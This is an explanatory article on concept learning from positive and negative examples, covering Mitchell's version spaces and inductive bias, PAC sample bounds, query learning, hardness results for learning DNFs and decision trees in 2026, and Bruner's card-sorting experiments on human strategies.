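# Concept Learning from Positive and Negative Examples, and How People Can Read What Was Learned

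## What it means to learn a concept from examples

Concept learning is the task of finding the rule that separates members of a category from non-members, given labelled examples of both. A child does something like this when adults call some animals "dog" and correct her when she uses the word for a cat. A spam filter does it when it learns to sort new emails from a few thousand already marked as spam or not. Psychologists gave the task its modern form in the 1950s, and it later became one of the basic problems of machine learning, in which programs acquire skills from data.

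Labelled members of a concept are positive examples, and labelled non-members are negative examples. Usually many rules fit the examples a learner has seen, and the learner settles on one of them. The rule it adopts may differ from the one the examples support, so anyone who wants to rely on the result has to identify both. A person may also be unable to read the adopted rule.

### Two definitions

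*A Study of Thinking* (1956), by the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, starts from the observation that people can tell apart far more things than they could treat one by one, so they group different things together and respond to them alike. The book describes objects by attributes such as colour or shape, and treats attaining a concept as a search for the attributes that distinguish members of a category from everything else. In *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, the computer scientist Sammut quotes the psychologists as saying that a concept is basically a "rule of grouping", which a person can apply to new instances. On this view, someone who has the concept of an edible mushroom can sort new mushrooms, not just remember which of last week's were edible.

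The standard definition in machine learning comes from the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* in Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). Concept learning means inferring a Boolean-valued function, which has only two possible outputs (yes and no, or 1 and 0), from examples of its input and output. Mitchell's running example is the set of days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. The learner sees a handful of days, each labelled with whether Aldo enjoys the sport that day, and must produce a function that gives the right answer for every possible day, including those it has never seen.

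Both definitions describe objects by attributes and require a rule that extends to new cases, but they differ in what the learner must have at the end. For the psychologists, concept attainment is something a person does, with effort and a limited memory, and the person ends up with a rule. Under Mitchell's definition, the learner may be a person, a program or anything else, and any function with the right outputs will do, even if nobody could put it into words. Most of the difficulty in reading what a learner has learned comes from allowing such functions.

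### A world of eight objects

Suppose every object is red or blue, round or square, and large or small. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible objects. A concept either includes or excludes each object, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts, counting the one that includes every object and the one that includes none.

Only a few of the 256 concepts have names that people would use, such as "red" or "red and round". The set of the large red round object, the small blue round one and the small blue square one is also a concept in Mitchell's sense, but probably not a useful one. The computer scientist Michael Kearns makes the same point in *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* with the example of a child learning to tell chairs from non-chairs. He writes that a randomly chosen set of objects would not interest us as a concept, because we expect a concept's members to be related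 in some natural and useful way.

The number of possible concepts grows quickly with the number of attributes. A fourth two-valued attribute, such as heavy or light, doubles the objects to 16 and raises the number of concepts to 65,536. A fifth raises it to more than four billion. Examples reduce the number, but slowly. With three attributes, a learner who knows only that the large red round object is in the concept and the small blue square one is not still has six unlabelled objects, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit the examples. Mitchell calls the set of concepts that fit the examples the version space. Whatever makes the learner prefer one of these concepts to another is its inductive bias.

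The available attributes also limit what can be learned. If the real category were "heavy objects", a rule about colour, shape and size would capture it only by luck. Rivest (1987) explicitly assumes in *Learning Decision Lists* that the given attributes are enough to define the concepts of interest, and most of the theory makes the same assumption.

### Ways of writing a concept down

The most direct way to write down a concept is to list every object and mark whether it belongs. The table does this for "red and round" and two other concepts built from the same attributes.

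| Object | Red and round | Red or round | Red or round, but not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, round, large | yes | yes | no |
| red, round, small | yes | yes | no |
| red, square, large | no | yes | yes |
| red, square, small | no | yes | yes |
| blue, round, large | no | yes | yes |
| blue, round, small | no | yes | yes |
| blue, square, large | no | no | no |
| blue, square, small | no | no | no |

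Formulas are shorter and are built from literals. A literal is a single attribute condition or its negation, such as "red" or "not red" (which in this world is the same as "blue"). A conjunction joins literals with "and", and a disjunction joins them with "or". In logic, "or" includes the case where both conditions hold, so the large red round object belongs to "red or round". The exclusive or, shown in the last column of the table, excludes that case.

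Any concept with at least one member has a formula that simply lists its members. "Red and round" has two, so the formula is:

(red and round and large) or (red and round and small)

This rule is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of several "and" clauses, and contains six literals. Since every object is either large or small, the size conditions are unnecessary, and the rule simplifies to "red and round", which has two literals. No single literal is enough, because "red" includes the red squares and "round" includes the blue round objects.

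The number of literals in the shortest formula that expresses a concept is its Boolean complexity. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed it as a measure of how hard a concept is for people, and described the full listing as the completely uncompressed form of a concept. With three attributes, the listing takes three literals for each member. How far it compresses varies a lot:

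| Concept | Members | Literals in the full listing | Boolean complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| red and round | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| red or round | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| red or round, but not both | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| none, or exactly two, of red, round and large | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Three of these concepts have four members each, but their complexities are 1, 4 and 10, so the number of members is a poor guide to complexity. The concept in the last row can hardly be compressed, because all three attributes matter for every object and the effect of each depends on the other two.

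Boolean complexity depends on which connectives the formula may use. Feldman allows "and", "or" and "not", so the exclusive or takes four literals, (red and not round) or (round and not red). It would take two with a dedicated symbol for "one or the other but not both". Finding the shortest formula is also computationally intractable in general, so in practice people rely on shortcuts that may miss it. For example, one concept contains the red objects other than the small red square, together with the small blue round object. Feldman gives a value of 6 for concepts of this form, based on a formula that follows this description, but "(red and large) or (round and small)" picks out the same four objects with four literals.

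Rules can also take the form of a procedure. In a decision tree, a person starts at the top, checks one attribute at each branching point, and follows the matching branch until it ends in a yes or a no. A tree for "red and round" needs two checks:

- Is the object red?
  - No: not a member.
  - Yes: is it round?
    - No: not a member.
    - Yes: member.

A rule list, which Rivest calls a decision list, is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule whose condition holds decides the case, and a final default decides any remaining cases. For "red and round" the list could be: if blue, no; if square, no; otherwise, yes. Rivest remarks that such lists are a natural way to state a general pattern with exceptions, since the exceptions can come first. For example, this list describes round objects except the large blue one: if blue and large, no; if round, yes; otherwise, no. Swapping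 the first two rules changes the concept to plain "round", because "if round, yes" then applies to the large blue round object before the exception does.

### The concept and its description

The two-literal formula, the six-literal formula, the tree and the list for "red and round" all give the same answer for each of the eight objects, so they are four descriptions of one concept. Kearns formally defines a concept as a set of objects and a representation as a way of naming that set. Rivest notes that one can view a formula as a written object, which has a size, or as a function, which has a value for each object.

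There can be far more written rules than concepts. In the water-sport example, Mitchell considers only rules that put a separate condition on each attribute, which can be a required value, "anything will do", or "nothing will do". There are 5,120 ways to write such a rule. But every rule containing a "nothing will do" excludes all days, so these rules all express the same empty concept, leaving only 973 different concepts. The same scheme in the eight-object world gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 written rules and only 28 concepts.

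The other 228 of the 256 concepts, including "red or round" and the exclusive or, have no description of this kind. Mitchell points out that whoever chooses the form of the rules also determines which concepts the program can ever learn, however many examples it receives.

Descriptions that agree on one set of objects may disagree on a larger one. Consider a medium-sized red round object. The formula "red and round" includes it, but the six-literal listing excludes it because that listing covers only large and small objects. Testing the two descriptions on the original eight objects could not have revealed this difference. The form of a learner's rule therefore matters when the rule is applied to objects the examples did not cover.

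### Reading a rule and working one out

There are broadly two ways to find out what a learner has learned. One is to read a rule that the learner produced. Some programs output a formula, a tree or a list and then use it to classify new objects, so a person can read the same rule that the program applies. In the water-sport example, one of the programs Mitchell describes ends with a rule that amounts to "sunny, warm, and a strong wind".

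Such a rule may still be hard to read. According to Sammut, Ryszard Michalski was among the first machine-learning researchers to care about readability. He designed a rule language in 1973 partly so that people could read the results, and he thought a readable description should have few "or"s and short "and" clauses.

The other way is to work the rule out from the learner's behaviour or internals. This is the only option when the learner sorts objects consistently, and in that sense has a rule, but has not written it down. People are often in this position. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gives the example of recognising familiar objects such as tables, a skill we have plainly learned but find difficult to put into words. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, raises the same difficulty, except that an investigator can at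 least inspect the numbers.

Inferring a learner's rule from its behaviour is itself concept learning. The investigator shows objects to the learner, records a yes or no for each, and looks for a rule that fits the answers. Suppose the learner accepts the two red round objects and rejects the large red square and the large blue round object. "Red and round" fits all four answers, but so does the rule list given earlier, which accepts every round object except the large blue one. The two rules differ only on the small blue round object, which the investigator has not tried. The investigator can easily try all eight objects in this example, but thirty two-valued attributes give more than a billion objects, so some will have to go untested.

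A stated rule is faithful if it matches what the learner actually does. When the written rule itself classifies new objects, there is no hidden rule for it to misrepresent, so faithfulness is hardly in question, apart from bugs in the program. When an investigator has inferred the rule, the learner goes on using whatever it used before, and the inferred rule may match that everywhere, mostly, or only on the objects that somebody checked. Likewise, nothing guarantees that a person's account of how they decide, or a language model's explanation of its answers, describes what produces the decisions.

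A rule can be easy to read and accurately describe what a program does, yet still be the wrong rule. Kearns imagines a program that learns to distinguish lions from other animals. A sensible rule would be "mammal, large, has claws, has four legs". But if all the examples come from a circus, the single condition "has claws" might be accurate enough, since a circus may have very few clawed animals besides its lions. That rule is readable and the program does follow it, but outside the circus it would classify badgers and house cats as lions.

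Kearns judges a rule only on the kind of objects that supplied the examples, so in the framework he uses, the circus rule is not a mistake. A user who means to apply the rule in the wild would consider it one. Faithfulness is how well the stated rule matches what the program learned, and correctness is how well it matches the category the user had in mind, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Because the rule is readable, someone who knows about animals can look at "has claws" and see the problem before the program is used on a badger, but a reader without that knowledge would have no reason to object.

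## Mathematical results on what examples can settle

### Four days and 973 concepts

Tom Mitchell developed version spaces in papers of 1977 and 1982. The idea is that a program should keep track of every rule that still fits the examples, not commit itself to one of them. In the water-sport example, Mitchell starts the program off with four labelled days:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
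| Sky | sunny | sunny | rainy | sunny |
| Air | warm | warm | cold | warm |
| Humidity | normal | high | high | high |
| Wind | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Water | warm | warm | warm | cool |
| Forecast | same | same | change | change |
| Enjoyed? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the other five attributes have two values each, so there are 96 possible days. The program considers only the 973 concepts that put a separate condition on each attribute. With so few, it could list them all and cross out each one that gets a labelled day wrong. The candidate-elimination algorithm gets the same result without writing out the list, which would be far too long in a problem with more attributes.

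The algorithm uses the fact that some rules are more general than others. For example, the rule "sunny" includes every day that "sunny, strong wind" includes, and some others. So the algorithm stores only the most specific and the most general rules that fit the examples. The rules that fit are exactly these and the ones between them.

When a positive example arrives, the algorithm loosens the specific rules just enough to include it and drops any general rule that excludes it. When a negative example arrives, the algorithm drops any specific rule that includes it and tightens the general rules just enough to exclude it. It keeps a tightened rule only if that rule still includes everything that at least one specific rule includes.

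| After day | Most specific rule | Most general rules | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | no day at all | every day | 973 |
| 1 | sunny, warm air, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, same forecast | every day | 64 |
| 2 | sunny, warm air, strong wind, warm water, same forecast | every day | 32 |
| 3 | no change | "sunny"; "warm air"; "same forecast" | 28 |
| 4 | sunny, warm air, strong wind | "sunny"; "warm air" | 6 |

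To exclude day 3, which was rainy, the rule "every day" needs a condition that day 3 fails. There are seven candidates: sunny, cloudy, warm air, normal humidity, light wind, cool water and same forecast. Four (cloudy, normal humidity, light wind and cool water) would also exclude a day Aldo enjoyed, so three remain. Day 4 rules out "same forecast", because Aldo enjoyed that day and its forecast was for a change.

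Six rules are left at the end:

- sunny, warm air, strong wind
- sunny, strong wind
- warm air, strong wind
- sunny, warm air
- sunny
- warm air

All six rules include the 8 days that are sunny and warm with a strong wind, and all six exclude the 32 days that are neither sunny nor warm. They disagree about the other 56. For example, three rules include a sunny, warm day with a light wind and three exclude it. A program that answers only when all six rules agree can therefore classify 36 days that nobody has labelled, and must answer "don't know" for the remaining 56.

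All of this assumes that every label is right. A single mislabelled day permanently eliminates the true rule. With noisy data, there may be no rule that fits every example, and the learner has to choose among many that fit almost equally well. The same problem arises with rule-learning programs.

### Why a learner needs a bias

The program can make those 36 predictions only because it is limited to 973 concepts. If it allowed every Boolean function of the 96 days, there would be 2⁹⁶ concepts, and 2⁹², or about 5 × 10²⁷, would still fit the four labelled days.

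For any unlabelled day, we can pair each function with the one that gives the opposite answer on that day and the same answer on every other day. Since the day is not among the examples, either both functions in a pair fit the examples or neither does. Exactly one of the two includes the day, so exactly half of the functions that fit the examples include it.

The same argument works for any unseen day and any number of examples. Even after 95 labelled days, two functions still fit, and they label the last day differently. A learner that treats all the fitting functions alike can only repeat the labels it has seen.

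A learner could favor some functions over others, for example by preferring those with short formulas, as people seem to do. It would then make predictions about unseen days. But the preference would not come from the examples, and a learner with the opposite preference would fit them just as well.

Mitchell makes this precise by defining inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions that turns the learner's guesses into deductions. Write L(x, D) for the answer that learner L gives for object x after training on examples D. The bias of L is a minimal set of assertions B such that, whatever the target concept and whatever the examples D of it,

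(B and D and x) logically entail L(x, D), for every object x.

For candidate elimination, B is only the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the target concept. Anyone who accepts it can deduce the 36 predictions from the four days. For a learner that stores the examples and answers only for days in those examples, B is empty. Mitchell also describes Find-S, which always uses the most specific rule that fits. It needs the further assumption that a day is a non-member unless the examples and the hypothesis space force the opposite conclusion. It therefore answers "no" for the sunny, warm day with a light wind, where candidate elimination has no answer. That "no" is wrong if Aldo does not care about wind.

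The assumptions may also be false, and the examples will not always reveal this. In the eight-object world, suppose the true concept is "red or round" and the learner considers only conjunctions. If the large red square and the small blue round object are labelled as members, the only conjunction that includes both includes every object. One blue square labelled as a non-member then rules out every conjunction, which shows that the hypothesis space was wrong. But if the labelled members are all red and the non-members are all blue squares, "red" fits every example and the error goes undetected.

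### How many examples are enough

Narrowing the candidates down to one exact rule can take a very large number of examples. Valiant's 1984 framework, now known as "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, allows some error and some chance of failure. Objects arrive at random from some source, each with its correct label, and the learner does not know how often the source produces each kind of object. The error of the learner's rule is the probability that it misclassifies a new object from the same source. For a chosen error limit ε and a chosen risk of failure δ, the learner must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule with error at most ε. Valiant also required the computing time to be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

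Suppose the hypothesis space H is finite and contains the target, and the learner outputs any rule in H that fits all m examples. Consider one bad rule, with error above ε. The chance that it gets a single random example right is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets all m right is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of concepts in H. So the chance that at least one bad rule survives is less than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

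m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With ten two-valued attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows:

| Hypothesis space | Number of concepts | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| one rule, chosen beforehand | 1 | 30 |
| conjunctions | 59,050 | 140 |
| every Boolean function | 2¹⁰²⁴ | about 7,130 |

A conjunction can require each of the ten attributes, require its opposite, or ignore it. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 concepts, plus the empty one. For arbitrary functions, the bound is larger than the number of objects, 1,024, so labelling each object once would take fewer examples. The bound is a sufficient number of examples, and fewer may be enough. If the source produces all objects equally often, a learner that only memorises labels will have seen 90% of the objects, on average, after about 2,360 draws. That is still far more than the 140 examples that are enough for conjunctions,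 because the memoriser learns nothing about one object from another.

The number of examples needed to learn a conjunction grows slowly with the number of attributes, and 360 are enough even for thirty attributes. Greater confidence also requires relatively few extra examples. With ten attributes, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number required from 140 to 179. Halving ε doubles the number required.

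The bound depends on the hypothesis space only through its size, |H|, so it is not a mathematical argument for simple rules. It would also be 140 examples for 59,050 functions picked at random before anyone looked at the data, even if none of them had a short description. Short rules do well here because there are few of them. If the target is not among them, the bound gives no guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to objects from the same source as the examples, so it does not cover using the "has claws" rule outside Kearns's circus. And low error does not mean that the learner has found the right rule. If two attributes always occur together in the source, no number of examples will show which one matters.

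The first row of the table shows how to test a given rule. If the rule classifies 30 fresh random objects correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error is at most 10%. Showing that the error is at most 1% takes 300 objects, again all classified correctly. The same test works for a rule inferred from a program's behaviour, with the program supplying the labels. The rule must be chosen before the objects are drawn, because a rule fitted to them would pass automatically.

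### What negative examples add

Without day 3, Aldo's only negative example, the most specific rule would still have been "sunny, warm air, strong wind", but eight rules would have remained instead of six. The two extra rules, "every day" and "strong wind", are both too general.

A learner can learn conjunctions from positive examples alone. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) reviews the method, which is a form of Find-S. The learner starts with every literal joined by "and", which no object can satisfy, and removes each literal that some positive example fails. It never removes a literal of the target, so its rule may miss some members but never includes a non-member.

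Disjunctions, by contrast, can be learned from negative examples alone. The learner starts with every literal joined by "or" and strikes out each one that some negative example satisfies. Positive examples alone help less, because if the learner knows only that a large red round object is a member, "large", "red" and "round" are equally good guesses. More generally, negative examples alone are enough to learn k-DNF rules, in which each "and" clause has at most k literals.

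The value of a negative example depends on the rules the learner is considering. A learner that does not know what form of rule to expect needs negative examples, because "everything is a member" fits any collection of positive examples.

### Learners that ask questions

The learners described so far use whatever examples they are given. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that choose their own questions. In a membership query, the learner picks an object and asks whether it belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole concept, and the reply is either "yes" or an object that the proposed concept misclassifies.

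In Aldo's case, the obvious first question is about the sunny, warm day with a light wind, because either answer leaves three of the six rules. If the answer is yes, the remaining rules are "sunny", "warm air" and "sunny, warm air". Asking about a sunny, cold day and then a rainy, warm one identifies the correct rule. Three questions are always enough in this case.

Questions are especially useful for learning conjunctions. Given one object known to be a member, the learner changes its attributes one at a time and asks whether each altered object is still a member. An attribute matters only if changing it turns the answer to "no". With ten attributes, ten questions identify the rule exactly, whereas the PAC bound guarantees a rule that is probably about right from 140 random examples. The ten questions work regardless of how the objects are distributed.

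The known member is essential and can save the learner a thousand queries. Suppose the learner has no known member and the concept contains only one of the 1,024 objects. Each "no" to a membership query eliminates one candidate, so finding the object takes 1,023 queries in the worst case. Angluin proves that for n two-valued attributes the worst case is 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

In the same problem, the number of equivalence queries needed can depend greatly on which sets the learner may propose. If it may propose only single-object concepts, it again needs up to 1,023 queries. If it may propose any set, one query is enough, because it can propose the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the object it is looking for. Angluin describes a general version of this strategy. The learner proposes the set of objects that more than half of the remaining candidates include, and any counterexample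 then eliminates at least half of the candidates. For the 59,050 conjunctions, 15 queries suffice. However, the proposed set may have no short description.

Queries need someone who can answer them. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours, where a program may be unable to generate a realistic image with exactly the features it needs for its query. A human expert also cannot easily judge whether a whole proposed rule is correct, so Angluin suggests checking it against random labelled examples instead. Queries are easier to use when an investigator is studying what a trained program has learned, because the program will classify as many made-up objects as the investigator tries.

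### When the form of the answer decides the difficulty

The sample bound assumes that the learner can find a rule that fits the examples. This is easy for conjunctions but can be very hard for k-term DNFs, which have at most k clauses. Pitt and Valiant proved that, for any k of 2 or more, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these concepts if its answer must also be a k-term DNF, unless NP = RP. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly, with a small chance of missing a "yes". Nearly all complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

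The proof turns timetabling into concept learning. Suppose a school has to put exams a, b and c into two time slots. One student takes both a and b, and another takes both b and c, so neither pair can share a slot. Every object has three yes/no attributes, one for each exam. Each exam gives a positive example in which only that exam's attribute is "no". Each clashing pair gives a negative example in which only those two exams' attributes are "no". The rule "b, or (a and c)" fits all five examples and gives a timetable. The exams missing from the first part of the rule, a and c, go in one slot, and the exam missing from the second part, b, goes in the other.

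In general, a rule with k clauses fits the examples exactly when there is a timetable with k slots. If the error limit is small enough, the learner must get every example right, so a fast learning algorithm would be a fast timetabling algorithm. Timetabling with three or more slots is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For two slots, Pitt and Valiant use a harder variant, in which a constraint can cover several exams and forbids only putting all of them in the same slot.

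Yet the same concepts are easy to learn if the answer may take another form. A k-CNF is an "and" of "or" clauses with at most k literals each, and every k-term DNF can be rewritten as one by choosing one literal from each "and" clause in every possible way. For example, "(red and large) or (round and small)" becomes:

(red or round) and (red or small) and (large or round)

The fourth combination, "large or small", is always true, so it can be omitted. To learn a k-CNF, the learner starts with every clause of at most k literals and deletes each clause that is false for some positive example. This takes polynomial time when k is fixed.

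The easier search needs more examples. With thirty attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 1,020 examples for three-term DNFs and about 225,000 for 3-CNFs, because the second hypothesis space is much larger. The learned rule is also harder to read. A DNF with three terms of three literals each turns into as many as 27 "or" clauses, and the rule that the deletion method outputs can have thousands, with no guarantee that it reduces to three terms. The rule can still be used for prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read what was learned.

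Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* (2007) that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNFs by outputting a DNF, even if the output may be longer than the target by any polynomial factor.

Work from September 2026 adds cases in which the form of the rule makes the difference. Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, constructed a class of DNFs that a program can learn efficiently from statistics of the labelled data, although no fixed list of polynomially many measurements, combined in a weighted sum with a cut-off, can express them all. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) gives an efficient way to find a rule that fits the examples when rules are built only from exclusive or. It is not known whether an efficient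 method can also keep that rule nearly as short as possible.

### Small decision trees

Decision trees raise the same difficulty, and it matters more there because people use trees largely for their readability. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, studied a learner that gets random examples and can also make membership queries. When the target can be written as a tree with s leaves, the learner must produce a tree with s leaves that is nearly always right. The paper proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for this would imply NP = RP. Earlier hardness proofs covered only learners without queries, and only very small error limits.

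Their proof starts from a network of points joined by lines. An object is a selection of points, and it belongs to the concept if it consists of exactly the two ends of some line. A tree for this concept can first check a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. If the selection contains none of them, it is not in the concept. The size of the smallest tree therefore depends on the size of the smallest such set, which is NP-hard to find. The proof enlarges the concept to make this dependence strong enough.

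The difficulty remains even if the learner is given the complete target as a needlessly large tree, so people cannot count on a fast method for reducing a correct tree to the smallest equivalent one. In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (2024), Koch, Strassle and Tan extended the result to learners that may use a tree larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as two.

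The best general method, published by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler in 1989, takes about n^(log s) steps for n attributes and a target tree of size s, ignoring constants in the exponent. The tree it returns can be about as large as that number, and nobody has improved on the size since. A 2022 method by Blanc and colleagues finds small trees in almost polynomial time if every object is equally likely and the learner can ask questions. The hardness proofs show only that for some sources of examples, every fast algorithm fails, and the data in a particular application may be much easier to learn from.

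### Which results survived October 2026

Results of this kind are all conditional. Each shows that a fast learning algorithm would contradict a widely believed but unproved assumption, and one of those assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a 3-CNF formula has a solution, or equivalently, whether the concept it describes has any members. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow describes its refutation in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI published an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, which is less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. Anthropic's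 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another computer-checked refutation.

*Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) showed that learning small trees in tree form takes more than about n^(log log s) steps, assuming a version of ETH for randomised algorithms. As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH leaves such conclusions unproven but not necessarily false. The paper also derives a stronger bound, which would match the 1989 method, from a conjecture about covering problems. That conjecture has not been refuted, but part of the evidence for it came from ETH.

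| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| k-term DNFs, answer in the same form (Pitt and Valiant) | NP ≠ RP | assumption open |
| DNFs, answer as a DNF up to polynomially longer (Alekhnovich and colleagues) | NP ≠ RP | assumption open |
| smallest or nearly smallest decision trees, with queries (Koch and colleagues, 2023 and 2024) | NP ≠ RP | assumption open |
| decision trees from random examples, answer as a tree of any polynomial size (Alekhnovich and colleagues) | no randomised algorithm solves SAT in 2^(n^λ) steps, for any λ below 1 | assumption open |
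| decision trees need more than about n^(log log s) steps (Koch and colleagues, 2022) | randomised ETH | assumption false |

The original theorem behind the fourth row assumes less than ETH, although the 2024 paper by Koch and colleagues lists the result under ETH. Its conclusion can fail only if SAT (the general version of 3-SAT) has an algorithm that runs in 2^(n^λ) steps for some λ below 1, and the new algorithm is much slower than that.

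The 2023 theorem on small trees still holds. The paper also concludes that even a subexponential algorithm for the problem is unlikely, but that conclusion was more persuasive when no subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT was known.

None of this will speed up rule-learning software. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the OpenAI algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the standard programs for solving such formulas. The post also notes that P versus NP remains open. If someone proved that P = NP, the NP-hardness results in the table would no longer be evidence that those problems lack polynomial-time algorithms.

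In November 2026, Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, decision trees are hard to learn even when the learner may answer in another form. Earlier results on trees had left this open, and for k-term DNF, answering in another form does remove the difficulty. The assumption concerns learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling systems of linear equations with small random errors from pure noise. Much of modern encryption relies on its difficulty. If no algorithm can solve LWE in dimension n in about 2^(n^0.51) steps, then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn trees with up to N leaves over N attributes, whatever form its answer takes. This result is also conditional, and what happened to ETH is a reason for some caution. But the LWE assumption is compatible with faster algorithms than ETH was, so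 an LWE algorithm with a running time like that of the new 3-SAT algorithm would not contradict it.

Concepts that depend on only a few attributes avoid all these obstacles. A learner can go through every small set of attributes and check whether some rule using only those attributes fits the examples. If the rule uses 3 attributes out of 100, there are 161,700 sets to try, which is quick for a computer, and by the sample bound, 206 examples are enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 10 relevant attributes out of 100, there are about 17 trillion sets. Pitt and Valiant's hard cases also involve many attributes. Their rules have only two or three clauses, but each clause can contain dozens of literals.

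## Experiments on how people search for the defining attributes

### Eighty-one cards

A learner that chooses its own examples can identify a conjunction from very few of them, as Angluin's results on membership queries show. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin had studied how people do this thirty years earlier. Their 1956 book, reissued as *A study of thinking* (2017), describes experiments with 81 cards, one for each combination of four attributes. The attributes are the number of figures (one, two or three), their shape (cross, square or circle), their color (green, red or black) and the number of borders (one, two or three).

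The experimenter thinks of a conjunction, such as "red circles", and the subject has to find it. For each of the four attributes, a conjunction either specifies one of three values or leaves the attribute unspecified, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possibilities. Excluding the one that specifies no attributes leaves 255 concepts.

In the selection version of the task, all the cards lie in front of the subject. The experimenter points out one positive card, and the subject then picks more cards one at a time and hears whether each belongs. In the reception version, the experimenter decides which cards the subject sees and in what order. A good strategy for reception is Find-S, which keeps the most specific rule that fits the cards so far.

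Selection gives the experimenter more to go on, because each choice of card is a clue to how the subject is searching.

### Four ways to choose the next card

Suppose the positive card shows three red circles with two borders. The rule can require only values on this card, so it either requires or ignores each of the four attributes (number, color, shape and borders). It must require at least one, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible rules. Lyle (1974), in *Psychological Differentiation and Strategy Choice in Bruner's Concept Attainment Tasks*, sets out the four strategies that Bruner and his co-authors described for narrowing these to one.

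Conservative focusing is the same one-attribute-at-a-time method that works for membership queries, with the positive card as the reference point, or focus. If the rule is "red circles", the search could go like this:

| Card chosen | Attribute changed | Answer | Conclusion | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two red circles, two borders | number | yes | number does not matter | 7 |
| three green circles, two borders | colour | no | the rule requires red | 4 |
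| three red crosses, two borders | shape | no | the rule requires circles | 2 |
| three red circles, one border | borders | yes | borders do not matter | 1 |

No strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than four choices, since three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight rules and there are 15. Conservative focusing also takes little memory. The subject has to remember only the focus card and whether each attribute tested so far matters, and never has to think about the set of possible rules.

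Focus gambling means changing two or more attributes at once. If the subject changes number and borders together and hears "yes", neither matters and only three rules remain. Two more choices identify the rule, so the subject saves a card. But a subject who changes number and colour together and hears "no" learns only that at least one of them matters. Twelve rules remain, and no method can be sure of finding the right one in fewer than four more choices.

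The two scanning strategies work with whole rules. In simultaneous scanning, the subject keeps all 15 in mind and picks cards that eliminate as many as possible. This can be as quick as focusing, but it is very demanding, and Lyle reports that Bruner's research did not find people using it. In successive scanning, the subject tests one guess at a time. Someone who suspects "circles with two borders" might pick a green circle with two borders and be told "no". That answer eliminates three rules ("circles", "two borders" and the two together), but someone testing a single guess may cross out only that guess.

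### Memory, and what the choices can show

To test the strategies under strain, Bruner and colleagues had subjects solve problems with the cards laid out in front of them and then without the cards in view. People who focused coped better without the cards than people who scanned. A scanner has to remember which guesses have failed and which cards made them fail, and can no longer look at the cards as a reminder.

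Later experiments on memory gave mixed results. McGlynn (1967), in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, let only some pairs of subjects use paper and pencil, and found no effect on any measure. This may be because two people can remind each other of earlier answers. Bourne, Goldstein and Link left earlier cards on view in a 1964 experiment, which Hislop (1970) reviews in *Cue-Sampling Strategies and the Role of Verbal Hypotheses in Concept Identification*. Their subjects learned faster as the number of visible cards rose up to five, but did worse with more.

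The researchers inferred who focused and who scanned by working out what each ideal strategy would do and seeing how closely each subject's choices matched. McGlynn notes that a strategy in this sense need not be a conscious plan. The method cannot distinguish strategies that lead to the same choices. For example, changing one attribute of the focus card splits the 15 rules into seven and eight, the most even split possible, so a perfect simultaneous scanner would choose exactly the cards in the table above.

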